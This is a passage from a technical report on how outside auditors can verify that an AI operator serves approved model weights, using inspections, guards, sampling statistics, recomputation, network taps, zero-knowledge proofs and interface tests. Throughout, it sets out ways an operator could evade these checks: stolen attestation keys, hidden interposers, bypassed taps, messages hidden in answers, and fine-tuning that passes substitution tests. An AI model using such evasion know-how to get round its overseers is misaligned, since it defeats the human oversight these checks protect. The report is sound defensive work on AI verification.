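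The operator or a carrier could open the crates during transport. The inspection at installation should find any interposer added on the way, and the factory reset makes any key stolen on the way useless. Seals on the crates therefore mostly protect against changes that inspectors can't see. In the BadRAM attack of 2024, for example, researchers reprogrammed a small configuration chip on a memory module, and the module looked the same afterwards.

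Baker and colleagues would also borrow a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors visit facilities during construction and compare them with the plans, looking for hidden rooms and pipes. In a data centre, a hidden room could hold undeclared servers that handle customers' requests while the declared ones handle the auditor's.

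Once the servers are in place, inspectors examine, reset and seal each one, as they would before an auditor's endorsement. A team of 20 could do this for 10,000 servers in six or seven weeks.

### Cameras and guards

Most data centres already have security cameras, but the operator controls them. Baker and colleagues propose cameras like the IAEA's, which reveal any tampering and which inspectors can check on site. The cameras needn't see any screens. If they cover both sides of every row of racks, software can check each door opening against the operator's repair records and send only the mismatches to the auditor.

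A camera that signs its pictures has the same weakness as the server it monitors, because the operator could extract its key and sign fake pictures. The auditor should therefore supply the cameras and take a few back to its own laboratory at each visit.

Banks and armed forces often use a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with something sensitive. The rule protects an employer from one dishonest employee, but here the employer is the suspect and could order two of its technicians to fit an interposer together. One person in each pair therefore has to work for the auditor. Some of the guards must also work for the auditor, to watch the operator's technicians. The operator's own guards keep out intruders and make sure that the auditor's people don't steal secrets. Racks could have two locks, with the operator holding the key to one and the auditor the key to the other.

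Staffing one guard post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time people. A site with four entrances to its server halls would need about 20 guards. That is fewer than the 30 or so inspectors needed to visit every server monthly, and it avoids the month-long gaps between visits.

Guards who spend years at one site may become too friendly with the people they watch, so the auditor should rotate them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, and an auditor could do the same for guards. Neither guards nor interviewers can see the operator install malicious firmware over the network, so the auditor still has to insist on patched versions.

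### Repairs and retirement

Repairs give technicians a legitimate reason to open servers, perhaps three or four times a day in a fleet of 10,000, by the previous section's estimate. A workable procedure might go like this.

1. The operator reports the fault, and users' software stops accepting the server's attestation.
2. A technician and someone from the auditor open the server together in front of a camera.
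3. The technician fits a spare part from a store that both sides keep locked.
4. The auditor's representative checks the memory sockets, photographs the inside and reseals the lid.
5. The operator resets the server, and the auditor registers its new identity.
6. Both sides seal the old part in a bag and keep it in the store until they agree what to do with it.

After a fire or a burst pipe, the operator may have to open many servers before an inspector arrives. Those servers could lose their registration until an inspector has examined them, regardless of why they were opened. The operator would lose some capacity for a few days but wouldn't be accused of anything, so an honest operator would have little reason to hide an emergency.

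The auditor and the operator also need to agree in advance what happens when a seal is broken or a camera fails. If the auditor accepts every excuse, the operator can tamper and call it a malfunction, but the operator will stop cooperating if every accident is treated as fraud. A trial period would show how often seals break by accident, and a higher rate later would justify a closer look.

A retired processor still contains a working key, and an operator that keeps the processor can take as long as it needs to extract that key. The auditor should remove the machine from the register on the day it leaves service, and could also ask the manufacturer to revoke the processor's certificate. Crushing the processor in front of both sides would be safer, but the operator would lose the resale value.

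### Taking parts to a laboratory

An inspector can see an interposer under a memory module. Finding extra circuitry inside a normal-looking module takes a laboratory, so the auditor needs the right to remove randomly chosen parts for testing.

The operator must not be able to predict which part the auditor will take, and the operator will want to know that the auditor isn't targeting a particular server for the secrets it holds. They can make the choice together. Each side picks a number from 0 to 9,999 and sends the other a hash of that number joined to a long random string. Then both reveal their numbers and strings. If the auditor picked 7,412 and the operator 6,105, the sum is 13,517, and dropping the ten-thousands digit gives server 3,517. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's.

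The laboratory can X-ray a memory module, read its configuration chip and send it back. The operator will probably want to exclude storage drives, which may hold weights or customers' data.

A thorough examination of a processor destroys it. If 200 of a fleet's 20,000 processors had been altered, the laboratory would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, that would cost $3 million, which is affordable once but not every month. A clean result also wouldn't be conclusive. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the doping, the impurities that make its transistors work. This change adds no wires and is very hard to see even with an electron microscope.

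### How many servers to inspect

Suppose an operator has altered d of its N servers and inspectors examine n at random. Each altered server has a probability of about 1 − n/N of escaping, so the chance that inspectors find at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^d

If inspectors examine 300 of 10,000 servers, they have a 97 percent chance of missing any given altered server. With 100 altered servers, the chance that they miss all of them is 0.97^100, or a little under 5 percent, so they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

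The IAEA plans its inspections with the same formula turned around. It decides what probability β of missing everything it can accept and calculates the sample size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

The last column of the table uses this formula with β = 0.05.

| Altered servers out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 percent | 9,500 |
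| 10 | 26 percent | About 2,590 |
| 100 | 95 percent | About 295 |
| 1,000 | Practically certain | About 30 |

The size of the fleet hardly matters if the altered share stays the same. If 1,000 of 100,000 servers were altered, about 300 inspections would still be enough.

These figures are based on inspectors always recognising an altered server. If they notice only half of the alterations, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 altered servers falls from 95 to about 78 percent, and they would need to examine 600 servers to bring it back to 95. Inspectors will also raise false alarms. If one unaltered server in 100 has a scratched seal or an unexplained mark, 300 inspections will produce about three cases to investigate.

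The arithmetic also assumes that the alteration is still there when the inspectors come. That is reasonable if the operator has left interposers in hundreds of servers to falsify their measurements, but an operator who wants to steal a key needs the interposer only briefly. Suppose the operator fits one to a single server for one day a year, and inspectors make 12 unannounced visits a year, examining 300 servers each time. The chance that they visit on that day and examine that server is 12/365 × 3 percent, or about 0.1 percent.

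### Counting what each key signs

Inspectors will almost certainly miss the theft of one key, so the auditor also needs the register of machine identities and the limit on each machine's output described earlier. This check is inferred from how the identifiers work, since no published proposal appears to describe it. The closest published idea is Scher and Thiergart's "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a verifiable registry of its chips' activities and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

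To supply the counts, users' software could send the auditor the machine's identifier and the time of each connection, without any of the conversation.

In an honest fleet of 10,000 equally busy servers, any given identifier would appear an average of 0.1 times in a random sample of 1,000 connections. If the operator used one stolen key for 1 percent of its traffic, that key's identifier would appear about 10 times. An auditor who investigated any identifier that appeared five or more times would catch this operator about 97 percent of the time, and would suspect an honest one less than once in a thousand samples.

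Real traffic is less even. A service may keep sending one customer to the same server, so the auditor should count each customer only once per sample. Some servers are also faster than others, so the auditor could measure the maximum output of a few machines under its own supervision and allow a margin above that. The margin can be generous, because an operator using one key for much of its fleet would exceed the limit by a factor of hundreds.

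The check doesn't catch an operator that stays below the limit. The operator could leave server 1 idle and let an unregistered machine use server 1's key to serve an unapproved model to one important customer. The total recorded for server 1 would look normal. The auditor would need evidence that server 1 was idle, such as its power consumption, to detect this, or would have to rely on cameras and guards to prevent the key from being stolen.

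### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors rely on counting too. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement makes accounting for nuclear material the fundamental safeguard, with seals and cameras as important additions. An AI auditor should probably give its accounts the same priority. But accounting can't detect the copying of a key as it detects the theft of plutonium, because the original key stays in place and nothing is missing. It can detect only the key's use.

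For decades, the IAEA's most common seal was a small metal cap closed over a wire. Staff photographed the random scratches inside the cap before issuing it. An inspector later cut the wire and sent the cap to headquarters, where staff compared the scratches with the photograph. A forger would have had to reproduce scratches they couldn't see without opening the cap. The seal could be cheap because the agency examined it in its own laboratory, but the agency could discover a broken seal only after an inspector had collected it.

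Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside a plant in Utah. The inspectors checked large objects leaving the plants and could measure or X-ray some of them without going inside. A similar checkpoint at a data centre could count the servers entering and leaving. It would be much worse at stopping interposers, because a technician can carry one in a pocket.

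Warhead inspections are the closest parallel to the problem with attestation. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but the host can't let them learn its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object's radiation and shows only a yes or no. The host worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show "yes". The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this from 1996 to 2002 but never put a system into use. Britain and Norway later built prototypes together.

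One technique from this work would suit an AI audit. The host can't let a device leave after it has measured a warhead, so the partners build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes another home to dismantle. Someone who rigged only some of the copies would risk exposure. An auditor could do the same with cameras, since a camera that has recorded inside the data centre may have to stay there, but the auditor could take an unused copy away to dismantle.

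Warhead researchers also learned to keep the electronics simple. A team at Princeton built a detector around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II, because nobody at the time would have had a reason to sabotage it for use in warhead inspections. After about three decades of work, researchers still have no accepted method for proving that an electronic device has no hidden weakness, and only very simple devices have come close to satisfying both sides. A server processor has billions of transistors, so rival governments are unlikely to agree soon on one that both trust, though they might agree on a camera or a seal reader.

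### What access auditors have at the end of 2026

No law or public pledge found so far clearly gives an outside auditor the right to open an AI company's servers.

| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Who chooses the outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audits | Yes, from 2028 | The company, subject to rules on independence |
| EU model evaluations | Yes | The European Commission |
| White House accord | No | The company |
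| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Only through each company's own agreements | The company |

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act's safety requirements. The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary", though the developer may restrict note-taking and insist on reviews at its own premises.

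The audit provisions don't mention hardware, but they offer an indirect way to check it, because the company must publish and follow a safety plan. An operator could choose, but isn't required, to promise in its plan to serve only attested, audited weights. The auditor would then have grounds to ask for the attestation records and perhaps the repair logs.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The article doesn't mention inspecting servers. The Commission might argue that attestation reports count as technical means, but like any auditor, it would then have trouble trusting reports from the operator's own machines. If it tests the model only through the interface, it can't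 be sure customers get the same weights.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a one-page voluntary agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Six companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. NVIDIA is one of them, so these meetings could be a place to discuss access to hardware.

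Anthropic has gone further on its own, announcing "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The hardware appears to be their work equipment, and nothing suggests that they may inspect servers. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions.

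Anthropic still does not give METR access to its model architecture. That would be an obstacle to attestation, because an auditor has to read the inference server's source code to trust the weight digest, and this code would normally reveal much of the architecture. Anthropic would have to relax the restriction or let someone else review the code.

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The list of what they may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. An assessor could perhaps compute a weight digest from a checkpoint, but the list doesn't include access to servers.

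Contact with staff is also limited. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others, but an employee who knew that someone had fitted an interposer still couldn't report it to Apollo in confidence.

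## Which checks work without trusting the operator's chips?

If an auditor can't rule out tampering with a server, it can check the server's answers instead. The auditor runs the audited weights on its own machine and sees whether they produce the same text. A stolen attestation key doesn't help the operator pass this check, because the auditor isn't relying on the server's signature.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

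The operator records the prompt, answer and settings of every request and sends the auditor a hash of each record. The auditor later picks some records at random, and the operator hands them over. The auditor confirms that they match the hashes, then reruns the prompts on its own machine to check the recorded answers. Because the auditor already has the hashes, the operator can't rewrite a record after learning which ones the auditor picked. Since the weights and prompts are confidential, the auditor's machine would probably be in a locked room in the operator's building.

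Comparing the answers is difficult because computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU's order of addition depends partly on its batch size, the number of requests it processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with its deliberate randomness switched off answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

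Most services also choose each token partly at random, so Karvonen and colleagues have the operator and the auditor use the same random seed, a number that determines all the later random choices. In a common sampling method, the model gives each possible token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "yes", 1.8 for "no" and 0.5 for "maybe", and the seed produces noise of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.8, so the chosen token should be "no".

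If the operator's record has "maybe" at this point, that token falls short by 1.6, far more than rounding could explain. A shortfall of 0.001 would be an ordinary near-tie. The auditor averages these shortfalls over many tokens. To get them, it feeds the operator's finished text through the model and checks each token given the ones before it, because a newly generated answer could diverge after one near-tie. In the tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

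The number of tokens the auditor needs depends on what the operator has changed.

| Change to the service | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits, or the wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| The model's working memory of the conversation stored in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Randomness setting raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | A few thousand on matching hardware, but unreliable for one model on mixed GPUs |

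Karvonen and colleagues set their detectors for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They didn't test fine-tuned copies of the audited model, which worry a safety auditor most. A copy that gives the same tokens as the audited model does no harm in that answer, but the auditor will miss a copy that misbehaves only on prompts outside the sample.

Users' software should supply part of the seed. Otherwise, the operator could try many seeds until one made the audited model produce the answer the operator wanted to give. The check must also cover normal requests, which use randomness, because an operator could serve the audited model only when a customer switches the randomness off, as Karvonen and colleagues warn.

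### Fingerprints and exact matches

The operator can also record some of the model's internal numbers, called activations, as a fingerprint of the computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator saves the 128 largest activations from the last layer after every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The auditor recomputes them, counts how many differ in rough size, and rejects the answer if more than 38 do. In tests on different GPUs and software, honest runs never had more than 28 mismatches. A secretly altered prompt caused at least 67, and a different model at least 125.

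Recording the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking took 81 milliseconds. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms or missed substitutions in their tests, but say that slight fine-tuning would be much harder to detect. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model using strangers' computers, used random *TOPLOC* checks to decide which contributors got paid. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

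An operator can get a valid fingerprint for an answer that another model wrote by running the audited model once over the finished text. Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a fingerprint of their own, argue that this second run cancels the savings from using a cheaper model. But they also say that processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, so some of the savings could remain. An operator that wants to serve an unapproved model to one customer wouldn't care about the extra cost. The auditor should therefore insist on shared seeds and use fingerprints only as additional evidence.

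Requiring outputs to match exactly would give the operator fewer excuses for a discrepancy. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU model, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were some quantized models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Of the conditions held fixed, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log one extra number for each pass through the model.

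The auditor doesn't need the same GPUs as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on a CPU, and tested it on a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. *Hawkeye* (2026) also proposes a way for an auditor to recheck GPU work on a CPU. The auditor could then choose a CPU that is easier to trust, though the check would probably run much more slowly than on a GPU.

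Another option is software that gives the same result at any batch size. According to *Vosti* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang now offer modes that do this, as does DeepSeek's software. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20 percent of throughput, whereas *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5 percent for an early version. DeepSeek claims its own version has very little overhead.

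Recomputation works only if the auditor's machine is intact and the records show what customers received. An operator could answer customers with a cheaper model and record the audited model's answers instead. Customers' software could prevent this by sending the auditor a hash of each conversation, which must match a record. But this covers only customers who run such software, and it doesn't cover the operator's own staff.

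### Following one request through a network tap

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, so it could provide a complete record. Stock exchanges already use taps for monitoring. A low-trust design drafted in 2026 for checks between rival states puts taps on every link into and out of a group of a few hundred AI chips. In an audit of weights, this design would handle a single request as follows.

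1. A customer's prompt arrives over an optical fibre. A passive splitter sends a copy of the light to the auditor's tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the auditor. The operator gets a copy of everything the tap sends out, so it can check that no prompts or weights leak.
3. The AI chips write an answer, which leaves over the same link, and the tap hashes that too. The operator stores the traffic and notes which hashes belong to which request.
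4. Days later, the auditor picks this stretch of hashes at random. Its choice enters a closed audit room through a one-way cable.
5. The operator brings the stored traffic into the room. If its hash doesn't match the tap's, someone has altered or lost the record.
6. A machine in the room runs the audited weights on the prompt. It doesn't receive the recorded answer, so it can't simply repeat it. A separate, much simpler device compares the two.
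7. Each side runs this check on its own equipment. If they agree, only the result leaves the room, through a device that removes any hidden signals.

The operator can probably afford the storage. If the 10,000 servers in the earlier example all ran at their assumed maximum, they would produce 17 trillion tokens a day, or about 70 terabytes at four bytes each. Protecting privacy is harder. If users encrypt prompts so that only a TEE can read them, the tap records encrypted text, and someone must keep the keys to decrypt it for an audit. The service can then no longer promise users that nobody else will read their prompts.

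The tap should also reveal work the operator hasn't declared, since requests for an unapproved model would normally cross the same cables. But if the auditor accepts approximate matches, the operator could hide messages in ordinary-looking answers. It could also add an undeclared request to a batch. Cankaya's exact comparison helps with both problems. It leaves no unexplained variation in an answer that could carry a message, and an extra request usually changes the rounding in the batch's other results.

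Baker and colleagues describe six independent layers of verification: network taps, security features in the chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think taps could be added to existing AI chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware beside the chips. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from traffic alone that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

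A tap can't record traffic that goes around it, so the auditor has to assume that there is no untapped cable and that nobody is sending data by radio or through the power lines. The operator could also have an undeclared data centre with no taps, and the auditor would need supply-chain records or intelligence to find it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator could show that an answer came from weights with a certain digest, without revealing the weights. The auditor wouldn't need a replay machine or have to trust the operator's chips, but generating the proof takes a lot of computation.

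Karvonen and colleagues cite timings for two proof systems. zkLLM took 986 seconds to prepare the necessary commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-13B. Repeating both steps for each of 2,000 tokens would take more than a month. ZKTorch needed about 2,646 seconds per token for the smaller Llama-2-7B.

But an auditor who samples answers doesn't have to prove every token separately, because one pass over the finished text could cover the whole answer, as with recomputation. Counting only the 803 seconds of proving time, one GPU could produce about 107 proofs a day and ten GPUs about 1,070. If all 1,070 proofs were valid, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of the day's answers were false. This would be useful and take fairly little computation, but proofs for frontier models would take more because those models are much larger than Llama-2-13B.

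In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided Llama-2-70B's computation into 163 chunks. The prover committed to the numbers passing between them, then proved only five of the chunks. Two were always the ones that connect to the prompt and the answer, and the other three were chosen at random. The proof took 1,259 seconds to produce and 46 seconds to check, and checking it didn't require the weights.

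An operator that falsified a single chunk in the middle would have a 3 in 161 chance of being caught, or about 1.9 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would take 160 separate audits of the same kind of cheating. The auditor also has to supply the random number after the operator has committed. Otherwise, the operator could calculate which chunks the proof will cover and keep changing its false data until the random choice misses them. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

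The system also proves the output of a copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, rather than the original model that serves customers. In tests, the two agreed on the most likely token only about 85 percent of the time, so a valid proof doesn't show that a GPU running the original model produced the answer. Lim and Yong acknowledge this. They also don't claim that their current software is zero-knowledge, and it might reveal something about the weights.

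Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee to save work. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and later demands proofs for some of them. The operator proves how far its answer was from what the claimed model would give, so ordinary rounding doesn't cause a failure. *TensorCommitments* (2026) commits to selected activations and avoids rerunning the full model. It reports an overhead of 0.97 percent of a model pass for the operator and 0.12 percent for the auditor.

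A proof of a computation needs no physical assumptions about that computation, so it holds even if the operator owns every chip and cable. The auditor still needs evidence that the customer received the proved answer and that no other answers came from undeclared machines.

### Testing through the public interface

Tests through the interface need neither the operator's cooperation nor access to its building. They still have the weaknesses described in the first section, but newer tests are better at distinguishing a different model from a legitimate change of settings.

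*CertClaim* (2026) reports that several older tests would mistake legitimate changes to a service, such as adding instructions to a user's prompt or changing how randomly it picks tokens, for a substituted model. *API-TAIL* (2026) avoids this by measuring how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. A change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model leaves individual answers that stand out. This helps when an operator sends only some requests to another model. When researchers adjusted other tests to tolerate the same legitimate changes, those tests could not detect a substitution affecting 10 percent of answers with 200 requests.

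Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, examine which software tools a model chooses rather than examining the text it writes. Their test detected all 630 substitutions they tried, but it also wrongly flagged honest services about 7 percent of the time when the provider had added its own instructions. A failed test is therefore a good reason to recompute some answers, but not to punish anyone.

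*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests resellers of model access and estimates what share of their traffic goes to a model other than the one claimed. This estimate could help an auditor judge how serious a problem is, though the published evaluation used fixed, controlled settings.

Fine-tuning remains the biggest gap in these checks. *CertClaim* points out that a model derived from the claimed one may still resemble it more closely than any other model on file, so tests that look for the nearest match will accept the derived model. An operator could therefore remove a safety behaviour by fine-tuning and still pass these tests.

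Interface tests require no physical assumptions about the servers. They are reliable only if the operator can't recognise the auditor's questions, so the auditor should send them from ordinary accounts and make them look like normal use.

### Combining attestation with recomputation

Attestation takes so little computation that it can cover every connection, but someone who has tampered with the hardware can fake it. Recomputation can expose the fake, but it covers only a sample of answers. The table covers the case where customers' software checks attestation and the auditor recomputes 1,000 random answers a day.

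| How the operator cheats | Attestation | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Serves a quantized copy to everyone on untouched hardware | Detects it | Detects it |
| Does the same with stolen keys or false measurements | Misses it | Detects it |
| Serves an unapproved model to one customer on untouched hardware | Detects it | Will probably miss it |
| Does the same with a stolen key | Misses it | Will probably miss it |
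| Runs an unapproved model for its own staff on undeclared machines | Misses it | Misses it |

After a month of clean results on 30,000 answers, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one answer in 10,000 had come from another model. The operator would then have to break into its own hardware to save money on a tiny part of its service. For a covert adversary that only wants to cut costs, this is probably not worth the risk.

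A customer who receives answers from an unapproved model is harder to protect. Suppose the service gives 10 million answers a day and ten of them come from that model. Over a month, the auditor's random sample has about a 3 percent chance of including one of those answers. Customers with a lot at stake could demand that their own answers be recomputed, which would make detection much more likely.

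Attestation and recomputation can also make each other more precise. Attestation identifies the machine and software behind an answer, so the auditor knows which program to rerun. If the recomputed answer doesn't match, inspectors know which server to open first. The attested program can also log the batch size and seed for the rerun. A false entry would usually cause a mismatch, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the log alone.

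*EigenAI* (2026), a company's description of its own system, combines TEEs with exact recomputation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the TEE only for the audit. The model runs at full speed on ordinary chips while the operator commits to hashes of its intermediate results. The customer later picks a block of layers, and a CPU with a TEE recomputes it. But the paper excludes attacks on the TEE itself, which belongs to the cloud provider. If the provider is the suspect, the auditor should supply that machine and keep it in a guarded room.

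### Who guards the taps and the audit room?

One objection is that this brings back the original problem, because an owner who can fit an interposer to a server can also swap a tap, run a cable around it or tamper with the replay machine. The tap may also have its own signing key, which the owner could steal.

The auditor has fewer things to protect. The 10,000 servers in the earlier example contain 80,000 GPUs, which would form 200 groups of 400. Inspectors would watch the connections around each group instead of searching every server for interposers. The audit room would need only one guard post. But the auditor would still need people or cameras in the server halls, because a technician could run an extra cable out of any group.

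The owner could rig a tap to hash made-up traffic while the real traffic went around it, but the made-up answers would still have to pass recomputation. The owner would therefore need to run the audited model as well as the one it was secretly serving. That would cancel most of the savings from serving a cheaper model, but it wouldn't stop an owner with a strategic reason to hide an unapproved one.

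Cheating this way would also leave more for inspectors to find. Unlike an interposer used to steal a key, a bypass cable or a rigged tap has to stay in place for as long as the cheating continues, so an unannounced visit during that time could expose it.
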